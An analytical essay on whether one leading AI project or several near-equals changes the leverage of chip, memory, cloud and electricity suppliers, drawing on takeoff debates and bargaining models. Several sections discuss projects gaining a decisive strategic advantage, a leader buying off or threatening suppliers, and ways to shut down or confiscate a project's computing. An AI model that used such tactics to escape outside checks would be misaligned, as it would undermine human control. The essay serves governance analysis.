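# One leader or several near-equals: how the number of frontier AI projects changes supply leverage

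## One leader or several near-equals, and what supply leverage means

A frontier AI project is a company or state programme that builds AI systems at or near the world's best. These projects need data centres, electricity and very large numbers of accelerators (chips designed for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and they depend on other firms for most of this. Anyone who controls one of these inputs can refuse to provide it, and so has some power over what a project does next. The extent of that power may depend on how close the other projects are in capability.

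When a chip supplier stops selling to the leading project, the effect depends on how far behind the other projects are. If the leader is three years ahead of everyone else, its progress slows, nobody else can do what it was about to do, and the supplier loses the only customer working at that level. If four other projects are four months behind, one of them will probably reach the leader's present level in about four months anyway, so the refusal changes little except which project is in front. But the supplier can sell the same chips to those four, so it loses much less by refusing.

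When several projects are nearly equal, cutting off any one of them can be both easier for the supplier and pointless. It may be easier because the supplier gives up less by refusing, and pointless because the refusal achieves little.

### Two kinds of race

The lead is the time the next project needs to reach the leader's present level. In a one-leader (or unipolar) race, one project is so far ahead that no other could soon take its place. In a near-peer (or multipolar) race, several projects are within months of each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) used a similar scale in slides on openness in AI research. He tentatively guessed that the gap between the leader and its nearest follower might be a couple of years if developers shared little, a few months if they shared a lot, and zero if they shared everything.

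Whether a race has one leader or several near-equals depends on the gap between the first project and the next, not on the number of projects. If one of five projects is three years ahead and the other four are bunched together behind it, the race has one leader. The four may compete fiercely, but only for second place, and if the leader stopped tomorrow, nobody would take over its position for three years. Two projects six weeks apart are near-equals even if there are no others. The number of projects still matters because it affects how many other buyers a supplier has. In the five-project example, the four trailing projects still want chips, so a supplier could refuse the leader and sell everything it makes.

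Many cases fall in between, and "soon" is relative to how long a refusal lasts. A one-year lead outlasts a three-month refusal but not a permanent one. Recent leads look brief, at least on public tests. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median stay at the top of one capability index at about seven weeks.

### Supply leverage and cut-offs

Supply leverage is the power to change a project's conduct by granting, withholding or pricing a physical input it needs. A cut-off is a refusal to supply a project, whether the firm decides this itself or a government orders it. A supplier can have leverage without cutting anyone off, since a threat, a higher price or a later place in the queue may be enough.

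The word "physical" matters because hardware is easier to withhold than data, algorithms or trained models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that those three are easy to copy and share. A chip is in one place at a time, large clusters of chips are hard to hide, and only a few firms can make the best chips.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that "dependencies create power", but how much power a supplier has over a buyer depends on each side's outside option, meaning what it would get from its best alternative if it walked away. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) gives the example of China buying coal from Australia. If Australia refused to sell, Chinese businesses would pay more and complain, but China would find coal elsewhere on the world market. A global bank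 that loses access to the system for clearing dollar payments has no alternative and stops being a global bank. Farrell reserves the term "weaponized interdependence" for cases like the bank's. Supply leverage is a broader term that also covers the coal case, though Australia's leverage there is weak.

### Who can refuse whom

The physical chain starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used for leading-edge chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. ASML, or a government that controls its exports, can deny these machines to a chip manufacturer.

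Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all design accelerators, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them and can refuse to make any designer's chips. A designer that sells its chips, as Nvidia does, can in turn refuse to sell to a buyer.

An accelerator also contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory stacked in layers and placed beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity, and any of them can refuse to supply a chip designer. A government can also force them to refuse. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American export controls effectively closed the Chinese market.

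Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC does this step too, so a designer that loses TSMC loses both chip fabrication and packaging.

The finished accelerators go into data centres. Some AI projects own their data centres, while others rent from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can refuse a customer.

Finally, every accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a utility or regulator can refuse power to a data centre's owner. Regulators do get involved at this step. Cen and colleagues record that in August 2026 the AI company xAI agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all its temporary turbines by July 2027.

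Lin argues in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that the United States and its partners also control a long list of lesser-known inputs to advanced chips, any of which they might be able to withhold.

The effect of a refusal depends on where in the supply chain it happens. OpenAI isn't ASML's customer, so ASML can only refuse TSMC or another manufacturer, which affects everyone who buys from that manufacturer. A cloud company can end one tenant's contract without affecting the others. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues for cloud companies as enforcers of AI rules on the grounds that rented computing power allows more flexible and specific control than restrictions on chip sales do.

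Refusals near the top of the supply chain are also slow to take effect. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processor part of an accelerator roughly 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and package it roughly 8 weeks before. If TSMC stopped accepting a designer's orders today but completed the work in progress, finished chips would keep arriving for nearly four months. By then, a runner-up four months behind would have almost reached the level the leader was at on the day of the refusal, but the leader would have advanced too because its chips were still arriving.

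Cen and colleagues tried to measure organisations' positions in this supply chain, using public documents that mention about 9,700 of them. TSMC ranks furthest upstream on their measure of who supplies whom. ASML, which supplies TSMC, isn't among the top-ranked organisations, probably because the search started from 36 AI model providers and the ranking leaves out organisations with few recorded ties. The ranking is therefore a better guide to who gets written about alongside AI companies than to who has the most leverage.

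### What a cut-off is for

A supplier or a government might cut off a project to stop some capability from existing anywhere, to slow or punish that project, or to make it accept terms. Near-peers affect these aims differently.

Near-equal projects weaken supply leverage most when the goal is to stop a capability. Suppose a government decides that no AI system should be able to design new pathogens. If one project is three years ahead, denying it chips may be enough for up to three years. If four others are only four months behind, the government has to deal with all five. Denying chips only to the leader could backfire. When a supplier can't meet demand, whatever it withholds from one customer goes to the next in line, and Epoch AI describes all three HBM makers as effectively sold out. The other four projects would then have more chips and might reach the capability sooner.

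Rivals make a refusal to supply more effective as punishment, however. A project that can't expand while its competitors can will lose customers, and probably staff and investors too. Another project soon reaching the same capability doesn't weaken the punishment and, if anything, is what makes it effective. By contrast, a project with a three-year lead could sit through a six-month refusal and still be comfortably ahead.

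The effect of near-equals on bargaining is harder to predict. A threat works when the project believes it and when losing the supply would be worse than accepting the terms. Near-equals make the threat more believable, because the supplier can sell to them instead. They also make any delay more damaging to the project, but this makes some terms harder to accept. If the supplier demands a six-month pause for safety testing and the nearest rival is four months behind, the project loses its lead by agreeing, much as it would by refusing. A demand that takes little time, such as admitting outside inspectors, would be far easier to win.

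One refusal can serve several of these purposes. Sastry and colleagues distinguish allocation, which influences who builds which AI systems and when, from enforcement, which responds to rule-breaking. They note that the categories overlap, and that withholding computing power from a rule-breaker belongs to both. It is therefore hard to judge whether a cut-off worked without knowing its purpose. For example, a refusal that sets one company back by a year while its rivals carry on punishes that company without stopping the technology.

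### New supply and computing power already in use

A firm that sells chips controls only the chips it hasn't delivered. Those already in a customer's data centre keep working and stay useful for some time. Epoch AI looked at leading AI chips from Nvidia's V100 onward and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model that developers trained on it. Individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. These periods start at the chip's release, so a project that buys late gets fewer years.

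A project that is refused new chips immediately stops growing. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing power added worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same pace, a project that holds a tenth of it and receives nothing more will hold about a twentieth nine months later. That is a serious loss for a project with near-equal rivals. A project with a three-year lead may care much less, because the chips it already has could be enough for what it wants to do, in which case the refusal comes too late.

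Taking away computing power already in use is a much stronger measure, and fewer parties can do it. Sastry and colleagues observe that most AI development happens on rented chips, so the owner of the data centre can switch off a tenant's machines. They describe how regulators could work with cloud companies to shut down a harmful system immediately. This doesn't work on a project that owns its hardware. Google designs its own accelerators and runs them in its own data centres, so someone would have to cut the electricity, win a court order or use force to stop them.

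It is reasonable to consider force here. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed a firm that had come to dominate the economy. He thought others were significantly more likely to confiscate many of the firm's productive assets than the firm was to get away with stealing the world's resources.

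Even switching off the machines leaves the trained model intact. Running a copy takes far less computing power than training the model did, and Sastry and colleagues stress how hard it is to find every computer that might be running one. Losing a data centre can halt a project's training for a long time, but the project may still be able to use the models it has already built.

### Rivals that share a supplier

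Whoever can refuse the leader can often refuse its near-peers too, although the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. Most of the leading AI companies use chips made by TSMC, whoever designed them, so TSMC is a shared supplier that could refuse all of them at once. A government with authority over TSMC could do the same.

Some companies depend less on outside chip suppliers than others. Google doesn't need Nvidia, but it does need TSMC. The Chinese company Huawei has gone further, turning to a separate manufacturing chain for its accelerators after American export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. A project that runs on Huawei's chips would carry on if TSMC refused to make chips for everyone else.

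For anyone who wants to stop a capability by cutting off supply, the lead that matters is the leader's lead over the nearest project that doesn't depend on the supplier. Suppose that the leader and four rivals, each four months behind it, all depend on TSMC, and that a sixth project, two years behind the leader, has its own source of chips. Refusing chips to the leader alone delays the next capability by about four months. Refusing them to all five might delay it by as much as two years, because the sixth project would then be the next to reach it. The real delay could well be shorter, since the five would still have the chips they already own.

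But refusing every AI company costs a supplier more than refusing one, because it can no longer sell to the others instead. How much more depends on the supplier. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers, with the rest going into phones, PCs and other products. TSMC's wafer factories would therefore have plenty of other work, while an HBM production line would have very little. Some suppliers, such as Amazon and Google, might even gain from refusing, because they build their own AI models and the AI companies that rent their computing power may be competitors.

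Christiano was commenting on a post about what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow world domination. A project heading for such an advantage would probably still need other people's chips and electricity, so its suppliers might be among the last outsiders able to hold it back. But if the project has near-equals, refusing to supply it alone may only determine which of them gets there first.

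## What theorists of AI takeoff have argued

Suppliers can hold a project back only if they notice in time that it is pulling ahead. How much time they have depends on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Most theorists of takeoff ask whether one project could end up controlling the world, and they rarely discuss chips or electricity. Their views on its speed still matter to suppliers, because a project has to keep buying chips during a ten-year takeoff but has no time to run short of them if the takeoff lasts a week.

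### A takeoff that lasts a week

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they took it up again on stage in 2011. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff.)

After Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), Hanson posted a summary of the position he was arguing against. In that summary, a crude AI starts making itself smarter, slowly and quietly at first. It then goes from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week and takes over the world without warning. It can outpace the society around it because, unlike people, it can change its basic mental architecture.

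If takeoff is that fast, suppliers have almost no leverage. Before it starts, the project looks like any other customer, and afterwards it is too late to refuse to sell to it. Hanson compared such a project to one side in a total war. Yudkowsky replied that he cooperates with the world every time he shops at a supermarket. A project could likewise keep buying what it needs in the ordinary way until it no longer has to.

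Hanson found the speed hardest to believe, because a week is much shorter than one team's usual lead over another, or the time others need to react. Bostrom made this comparison a general rule in *Superintelligence* (2014). If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen.

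If a project has a four-month lead and takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes more than three months before its rival begins. If takeoff lasts five years, the two projects' takeoffs overlap for all but four months at each end. Even then, the projects may not stay close in ability. A four-month lead makes the leader about 1.26 times as capable as its rival if some measure of capability doubles every year, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. Faster growth can therefore turn a near-peer race into something like a one-leader race even if the lead in months stays the same.

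Chip makers couldn't stop a takeoff that lasted a week, because chips already in production would keep arriving for months after TSMC refused to make more. A cloud company or an electricity utility could switch the project off within that week, but only if it realised what was happening.

Nobody has seen a takeoff, so the 2008 debate relied on analogies and guesses about growth rates. A sudden takeoff by an unnoticed project has since become less likely, because the leading systems have come from projects that bought enormous numbers of chips, and projects of that size are hard to overlook. But a project that already owns those chips might still improve its software very quickly.

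### Growth that depends on everyone else

Hanson had expressed doubts before the debate, in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), where he argued that people who think about the future expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. Humans evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used, and he suspects that futurists still picture the world this way. The modern world is rich because people specialise and trade, and a town or country that had to make everything itself would be far poorer.

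He applied this to what he called a local singularity, in which a small group makes sudden advances and grows big enough to take over everything. This requires a technology that a small group can keep advancing without help from progress elsewhere, and those advances alone must be enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology. He gave chips as one example of the opposite, since smaller ones keep getting harder to design and the industry copes because a richer world can spend more on the problem.

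Hanson's discussion of nanotechnology shows how limited the effect of a single breakthrough can be. At the time, he put manufacturing at about 15% of GDP and its machinery and other physical capital at about 5%. Control over individual atoms could make the physical capital cheap. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, someone would also have to automate the whole process, including quality control, waste handling and recovery from errors. By the same reasoning, an AI project that could design a perfect chip would still need someone to manufacture it.

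If Hanson is right, suppliers have a lot of leverage. A project that is cut off has to become self-sufficient, which he thought hardly anyone would choose to do. He accepted that isolated groups become more capable over time, but expected connected groups to stay well ahead. A project that lost its suppliers while its rivals kept theirs would therefore fall behind, even if it had better algorithms.

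His forecasts about software have been less accurate. He expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass as human in conversation. Today one model can converse on almost any subject, so software has become more self-contained than he expected. But these models run on chips that depend on ASML, TSMC and three memory makers, which is the kind of interdependence he described.

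Hanson thought the AI revolution would be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways, as various people improved each invention over decades.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) also expected continuous progress, but much faster. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one that will already be changing the economy.

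Suppliers would then have years of warning, as they would see AI earning large sums and understand how much depended on their products. They would probably also have several projects to choose from. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a short wiki note, guesses that Christiano doubts one project would win outright because the runners-up would have AI almost as capable and could fight back fairly well. Those runners-up would also limit what a supplier could achieve by refusing to supply the leader.

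### Can a gradual takeoff still have one winner?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) improves that argument and then explains why he later decided that a key step was wrong.

Kokotajlo thinks that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could probably have taken over the world. If an AI takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough. Technology companies quite often have leads of that size. During the Industrial Revolution, ideas had decades to spread out of whole economies through spying and leaks, but one AI company might keep its ideas secret for the few years that matter.

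He confused the number of ideas the leader has and its rival lacks with the time the rival would need to find them. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival would need a year to find them. If everyone starts discovering ideas ten times as fast, the leader still has 100 secret ideas, but its lead in time shrinks from a year to about five weeks.

In a simple model by Kokotajlo, a project that can use N ideas discovers new ones at a rate of kN, so its stock of ideas grows in proportion to e^(kt). If the leader and a rival both keep their ideas secret, and the rival follows the same path τ years later, the rival stays τ years behind, although the difference in the number of ideas keeps growing. The leader's lead in time becomes much shorter if it makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, because public research speeds up both projects.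 Keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

The correction makes it more likely that a gradual takeoff stays a race between near-equals, but it doesn't rule out a single winner. A commenter asked whether the ability to take over depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If the lead in ideas matters more, a project six weeks ahead could be dangerously strong, and a runner-up six weeks behind would be a poor substitute for it. The model can't settle this because it doesn't estimate how much military or economic power ideas would provide.

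It also leaves out chips. A project can keep its ideas to itself, but it has to get hardware from someone else, and secrecy makes the hardware harder to pay for. Kokotajlo lists the income a project gives up by not selling its innovations among the things that could shorten a lead. Christiano similarly objected that a project needs inputs from the rest of the economy, so projects that trade should grow faster than those that use their technology only in-house. A secretive leader would have to rely on investors, a parent company or a government to keep paying its suppliers.

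Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. The difference matters for supply because a large country has some suppliers within its own borders and can order them to deliver, whereas a company has to persuade its suppliers. Kokotajlo imagined a company using its technology to gain control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, rather than going to war with it. If that worked, the company could use the state's power over suppliers.

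### Which suppliers each kind of explosion needs

A project's dependence on suppliers also varies with what is driving its progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, describes how AI could help build better AI. If this makes progress extremely fast, the result is an intelligence explosion. AI could write better software, design better chips, or run the robots that build more chip factories. Forethought expects AI to take over these tasks in that order, so the paper describes three possible explosions, each adding a task to the one before.

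The table uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
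| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | About 75% | About 18 orders of magnitude |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | About 23 orders of magnitude, using energy available on Earth |

Forethought calls these percentages very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. A refusal to supply chips would be one such obstacle, so the 90% for a full-stack explosion doesn't account for resistance from suppliers.

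Chip makers have the least power in a software explosion, because the project can keep improving after deliveries stop by getting more out of the chips it already has. Forethought expects whoever owns the existing chips and the best algorithms to be in control. The project's electricity supplier therefore still has leverage, and so does the chips' owner if the project rents them. Twelve orders of magnitude of software improvement would equal twelve years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year, without any new hardware.

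The number of chips still matters, because a project with more of them can go through a software explosion faster. A chip supplier has the most influence before the explosion starts, since a project can do without new chips for a while once it is under way. If the supplier refuses a project a year earlier, the project will start the explosion with fewer chips and might no longer be in first place. But the evidence that would justify refusing may appear only once the explosion has begun.

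In an AI-technology explosion, the project also needs better chips. Forethought thinks this would give significant indirect power to the companies that make chips and chipmaking machines, and to the countries where they operate, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An AI system can design a new chip, but someone has to adapt a factory and make it. Experienced researchers teach much of the knowledge this requires to their apprentices, and it never reaches an AI company, so the project would have trouble training AI to replace those researchers.

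Chip companies wouldn't all benefit equally. A designer such as Nvidia looks easiest to replace, because design is mostly thinking and factories can often start making new designs immediately. TSMC would be much harder to replace, since new designs are useless until it makes them. ASML is also hard to replace, but its leverage works slowly because its engineers have to build an improved machine and install it in a factory before it affects chip supply, and the older machines keep running in the meantime.

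A full-stack explosion needs mines, construction and power stations as well as chip factories. Forethought expects this to spread power most widely, and to bring in countries such as China and Saudi Arabia that can expand their industry quickly. But each additional supplier doesn't necessarily gain much leverage, because if the owner of one copper mine refuses to sell, the project can buy from another. Governments may have more leverage than individual firms, because they can refuse permits, land and electricity for a whole industrial site. China already has much of the industry a full-stack explosion would need, so a Chinese project would have less to fear from foreign suppliers than an American one that depended on several allies.

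Suppliers might lose their leverage and later regain it. In a scenario that Forethought calls bumpy, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and further progress depends on better chips and more factories. A chip maker that had been irrelevant for several months would then matter a great deal. In Forethought's rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories much faster. By the time the leader needed suppliers again, it might be able to replace some of them.

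### Would suppliers combine against a lone leader?

According to balance-of-power theory in international relations, weaker states tend to combine against one that threatens to dominate them. The same could happen with AI supplies. If one project is three years ahead, the governments of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and nearly every other AI company, have reason to worry about what it will do. They could agree to withhold chips and equipment until the leader accepts limits. If several projects are nearly equal, there is no such common enemy. Each supplier or government may prefer a different project, perhaps because it has invested in that project or is in the same country. It might gladly help cut off a rival, but it would be reluctant to join an embargo that included its favourite.

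If this is right, having several nearly equal projects makes it easier for suppliers to cut off one of them but harder to cut off all of them. When there is a single leader, suppliers are more likely to refuse jointly, and their refusal is more useful.

However, suppliers have to see the lead before they can act on it, and governments don't always react quickly even to alarming information. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a set of scenarios about AI and the nuclear powers, notes that foreign governments did not inspect the secret Soviet biological weapons programme until two years after a defector revealed it. A two-year delay would be far too long in a software explosion, though possibly short enough in a full-stack one.

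Countries also often fail to unite even when they can see the danger. Kokotajlo points out that the second to tenth most powerful states could together beat the most powerful one, yet they don't usually try. Each would rather leave the effort and risk to the others, and some benefit from good relations with the strongest state.

The leader can encourage this. In one of the *Geopolitical Singularity* scenarios, other nuclear powers discover that a country is close to a decisive advantage. The country offers them token concessions, they underestimate the danger, and it uses the extra months to finish. In another, they demand concessions that remove its advantage, and it has to join a multinational project. These are one writer's scenarios rather than evidence, and they involve threats between states rather than refusals to supply. But they show that the outcome depends on whether the other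 powers can tell a token concession from a real one.

A leader might use the same tactic on its suppliers, with access to its AI as the reward. This works better if the suppliers can replace one another, as the three makers of high-bandwidth memory can, at least in part. The leader could offer its best engineering AI to any of them that keeps selling. A firm that refused while a competitor accepted would lose a customer and fall behind technically, and the leader would still get at least some of the memory it needs. All three might therefore sell, even if they would all prefer to refuse together.

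The leader has a harder task when suppliers do different jobs, because it has to satisfy every supplier that nobody can replace. Winning over all three memory makers doesn't help if TSMC refuses to manufacture the processors. One irreplaceable supplier may therefore be able to block the leader without others joining in. Among the middle powers, this puts Taiwan in a stronger position than South Korea, whose two memory makers could lose the business to the American company Micron. It also makes Taiwan the obvious place to apply pressure, and a leader backed by a powerful government could use threats as well as offers.

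Access to AI is also awkward to trade for supplies. If the leader lets suppliers use its best systems, it gives away some of its advantage, and they might use those systems to help a runner-up. If it offers only older systems, a supplier may decide to wait for the next project to catch up, which is reasonable if the runner-up is four months behind but not if it is three years behind. A long lead gives suppliers more reason to fear the leader, but also more reason to accept its offer, because nobody else can match it for years. It is impossible to tell from theories of takeoff which reason is stronger, because that depends on how much the leader offers and whether suppliers trust it to keep its word once it no longer needs them.

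## Bargaining models of buyers and suppliers

Whether suppliers resist a leading project depends partly on how much each side would lose if they stopped trading. Bargaining models compare what each party gets from a deal with its outside option, which is what it would get without the deal. Most come from sociology and economics, and they treat an AI project much like any other buyer.

### Power as the other side's dependence

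The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling someone powerful without saying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set this equal to B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. B usually has some power over A too, because A wants something in return.

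Emerson gives the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with, so they take turns choosing the game. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and meets A but not B. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, because B wants to play as much as before but A no longer needs B as much. If A is a chip supplier and B is the leading project, the new child corresponds to a near-peer project.

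Emerson expected the weaker party to try to restore the balance. A project in this position could write more efficient software so that it needs fewer chips, or look for another supplier. It could make the supplier need it more, perhaps by providing AI that the supplier can't get elsewhere. It could also agree with the other buyers to refuse to deal unless the supplier treats each of them acceptably. Such an agreement is difficult in a close race, because the other buyers may be glad to see the leader lose its chips.

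The economist Albert Hirschman had applied similar reasoning to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He described an "influence effect", in which a dominant state arranges its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. Hardly anyone cited the book at first, according to *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, but it has since become a foundation of "geoeconomics", the study of how states use trade and finance to get their way.

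Emerson's rule gives directions but not amounts. He thought that only evidence could show how strongly wanting something and having alternatives each affect dependence.

### What it costs to refuse the leader

Near-peers make it easier for a supplier to cut off the leading project, because the supplier loses less by selling to one of them instead. Suppose a supplier has one batch of chips, which is worth 100 to the leader, so the leader would pay at most 100. If the chips are worth 90 to the next-best user and it would pay that much, refusing the leader costs the supplier at most 10. If they are worth only 10 to the next-best user, refusing can cost the supplier up to 90.

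A company three years behind the leader might still get 90 from the batch by running older models for paying customers, so the second-best use of the chips isn't always the second-best AI project. A supplier could then refuse to sell even to a leader that far ahead and lose little money. Its loss depends on how much other buyers will pay, and the lead in months is only a rough guide to that.

One runner-up may also be too few to give the supplier much leverage. Once the supplier has refused the leader, a lone runner-up that values the chips at 90 might offer only 45, because it knows that nobody else wants them as much. Two runners-up that each value the chips at 90 would bid against each other and push the price back towards 90.

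A supplier's refusal to sell also hurts the leader less when competition has already raised the price. If the leader pays 95 for chips worth 100 to it, losing them costs it only 5, unless it is also harmed by a rival getting them. A supplier that charges nearly what the chips are worth to the leader therefore has little left to threaten it with. The supplier can use its leverage to ask for a higher price or better conduct, but asking for more of one leaves less leverage for the other. A government that controls exports doesn't collect the price, so its leverage comes from the profit the supplier leaves to the project.

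### Dividing the gains

The Shapley value is one way to work out how the parties might divide the 100. It supposes that the parties join one at a time, and measures how much each adds to what the group can earn. Each party's share, its Shapley value, is the average amount it adds over all possible orders of joining.

One supplier and one project can earn 100 together but nothing alone, so whichever joins second adds the full 100. Each is equally likely to join second, so each gets 50, the average of what it adds.

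Now suppose two identical projects want the single batch. The supplier adds 100 unless it arrives first. It arrives first in a third of the orders, so its share is two thirds. With n identical projects, the supplier arrives first in 1/(n + 1) of the orders and its share is n/(n + 1). A project adds something only if it arrives second, right after the supplier.

If there are two suppliers and either could provide everything the one project needs, the positions reverse and the project gets two thirds. But if both suppliers are indispensable, for example because one makes the processors and the other makes the only suitable memory, no value is created until all three parties have arrived. Each party arrives last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third.

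| Parties | Each supplier's share | Each project's share |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier, one project | 50 | 50 |
| One supplier, two projects | 67 | 17 |
| One supplier, five projects | 83 | 3 |
| Two interchangeable suppliers, one project | 17 | 67 |
| Two indispensable suppliers, one project | 33 | 33 |
| Two indispensable suppliers, two projects | 42 | 8 |

These shares are a benchmark rather than a forecast. In an open auction, two identical projects would bid the price up to 100 and leave nothing for themselves. A supplier that wanted to keep both as customers for years might charge much less than it could. (Experimenters have tested how closely real people follow predictions of this sort.)

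The projects can also be unequal. If the batch is worth 100 to the leader and 90 to a single runner-up, the supplier's Shapley value is 65. If the supplier refuses the leader, it splits 90 with the runner-up and gets 45, a loss of 20. If the runner-up values the batch at only 10, the supplier starts with about 52 and ends with 5, a loss of about 47. The supplier still loses much less by refusing the leader when the runner-up is a near-peer, but the loss of 20 exceeds the earlier maximum of 10 because the runner-up no longer pays the full value.

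The AI industry looks more like the rows with few suppliers and several projects. In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) measures concentration at each stage of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so it reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174, compared with about 1,150 for the use of frontier models. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is one for lithography and between eight and nine for models. These figures don't show how close the model developers are in technical ability, because a project can be far ahead without having most of the users.

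Suppliers gain by combining only if they can replace each other. Two interchangeable suppliers bargaining separately with one project get 33 out of 100 between them, and would get 50 if they bargained as one. Two indispensable suppliers already get 67 between them, so combining would reduce their share to 50. The three memory makers, which can replace each other, therefore have more reason to bargain together than TSMC and ASML, which are both indispensable. Competing buyers can also gain by combining. Two projects competing for one batch of chips get 33 between them, and would get 50 if they negotiated together and shared the chips.

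### Enough chips for everyone

Extra buyers strengthen the supplier in these examples because there is only one batch. Suppose instead that the supplier has a batch for every project, and that one project's success doesn't harm the others. Each sale is then a separate deal worth 100, and the Shapley value splits each one 50/50, however many projects there are. The supplier can't threaten to sell a project's batch to another project, because the others already have all the chips they need.

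Extra projects still make losing one customer easier for a supplier to bear. If it refuses to sell to its only customer, it loses all its income, but if it has five customers and refuses one, it loses a fifth. The lost sale is worth 50 in both cases, but a chip maker with expensive factories to pay for may survive losing a fifth of its income and go bankrupt if it loses all of it.

Even a small shortage changes the shares. With five projects and four batches, the supplier gets about 58% of the total value. Its share rises to 67% with three batches, 75% with two and 83% with one. The supplier's leverage over each project therefore depends on whether chips are scarce, as they are now, and on how many near-peers there are.

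Rivalry can have the same effect without any shortage. Suppose two projects each earn 60 if both have chips and nothing if neither does. If only one has them, it earns 100 and the other loses 40 because customers leave it. Each project would pay up to 100 for its batch whether or not its rival buys, since the chips turn a loss of 40 into earnings of 60 if the rival buys and raise earnings from zero to 100 if it doesn't. The supplier could therefore charge each of them 99, although together they earn only 120 from the chips. Each would end up 39 worse off than if neither had bought any, but a project that refused while its rival bought would lose 40.

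The supplier might demand safety measures rather than money. Each project would accept burdensome terms to avoid being left without chips, provided that its rival had to accept the same terms or could buy the chips whether or not the first project accepted. Competition between near-equal projects can therefore increase supply leverage even when the supplier has plenty to sell, but only if they are competing for the same customers. Projects selling different kinds of AI to different people could each refuse without losing anything to the other.

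### How alternatives weaken coercion

Governments that threaten to withhold supplies often want something other than money. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country, or hegemon, that controls an important input and threatens to withhold it from foreign firms unless they pay, change what they trade or make political concessions. A firm complies only if losing the input would leave it worse off. The hegemon's power over the firm is therefore the gap between what the firm earns with the input, before meeting any demands, and what it earns without it.

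Any alternative source of the input narrows this gap, and even a small one can make a large difference. When the hegemon withdraws its share of a set of foreign supplies, the price of that set rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here ω is the share of spending on those supplies that goes to the hegemon. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is higher when buyers can switch between sources more easily, and it must be above 1.

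| Share the hegemon controls | Price rise if switching is hard (σ = 2) | Price rise if switching is easier (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.15 times |
| 85% | 6.7 times | 1.46 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 1.82 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.51 times |

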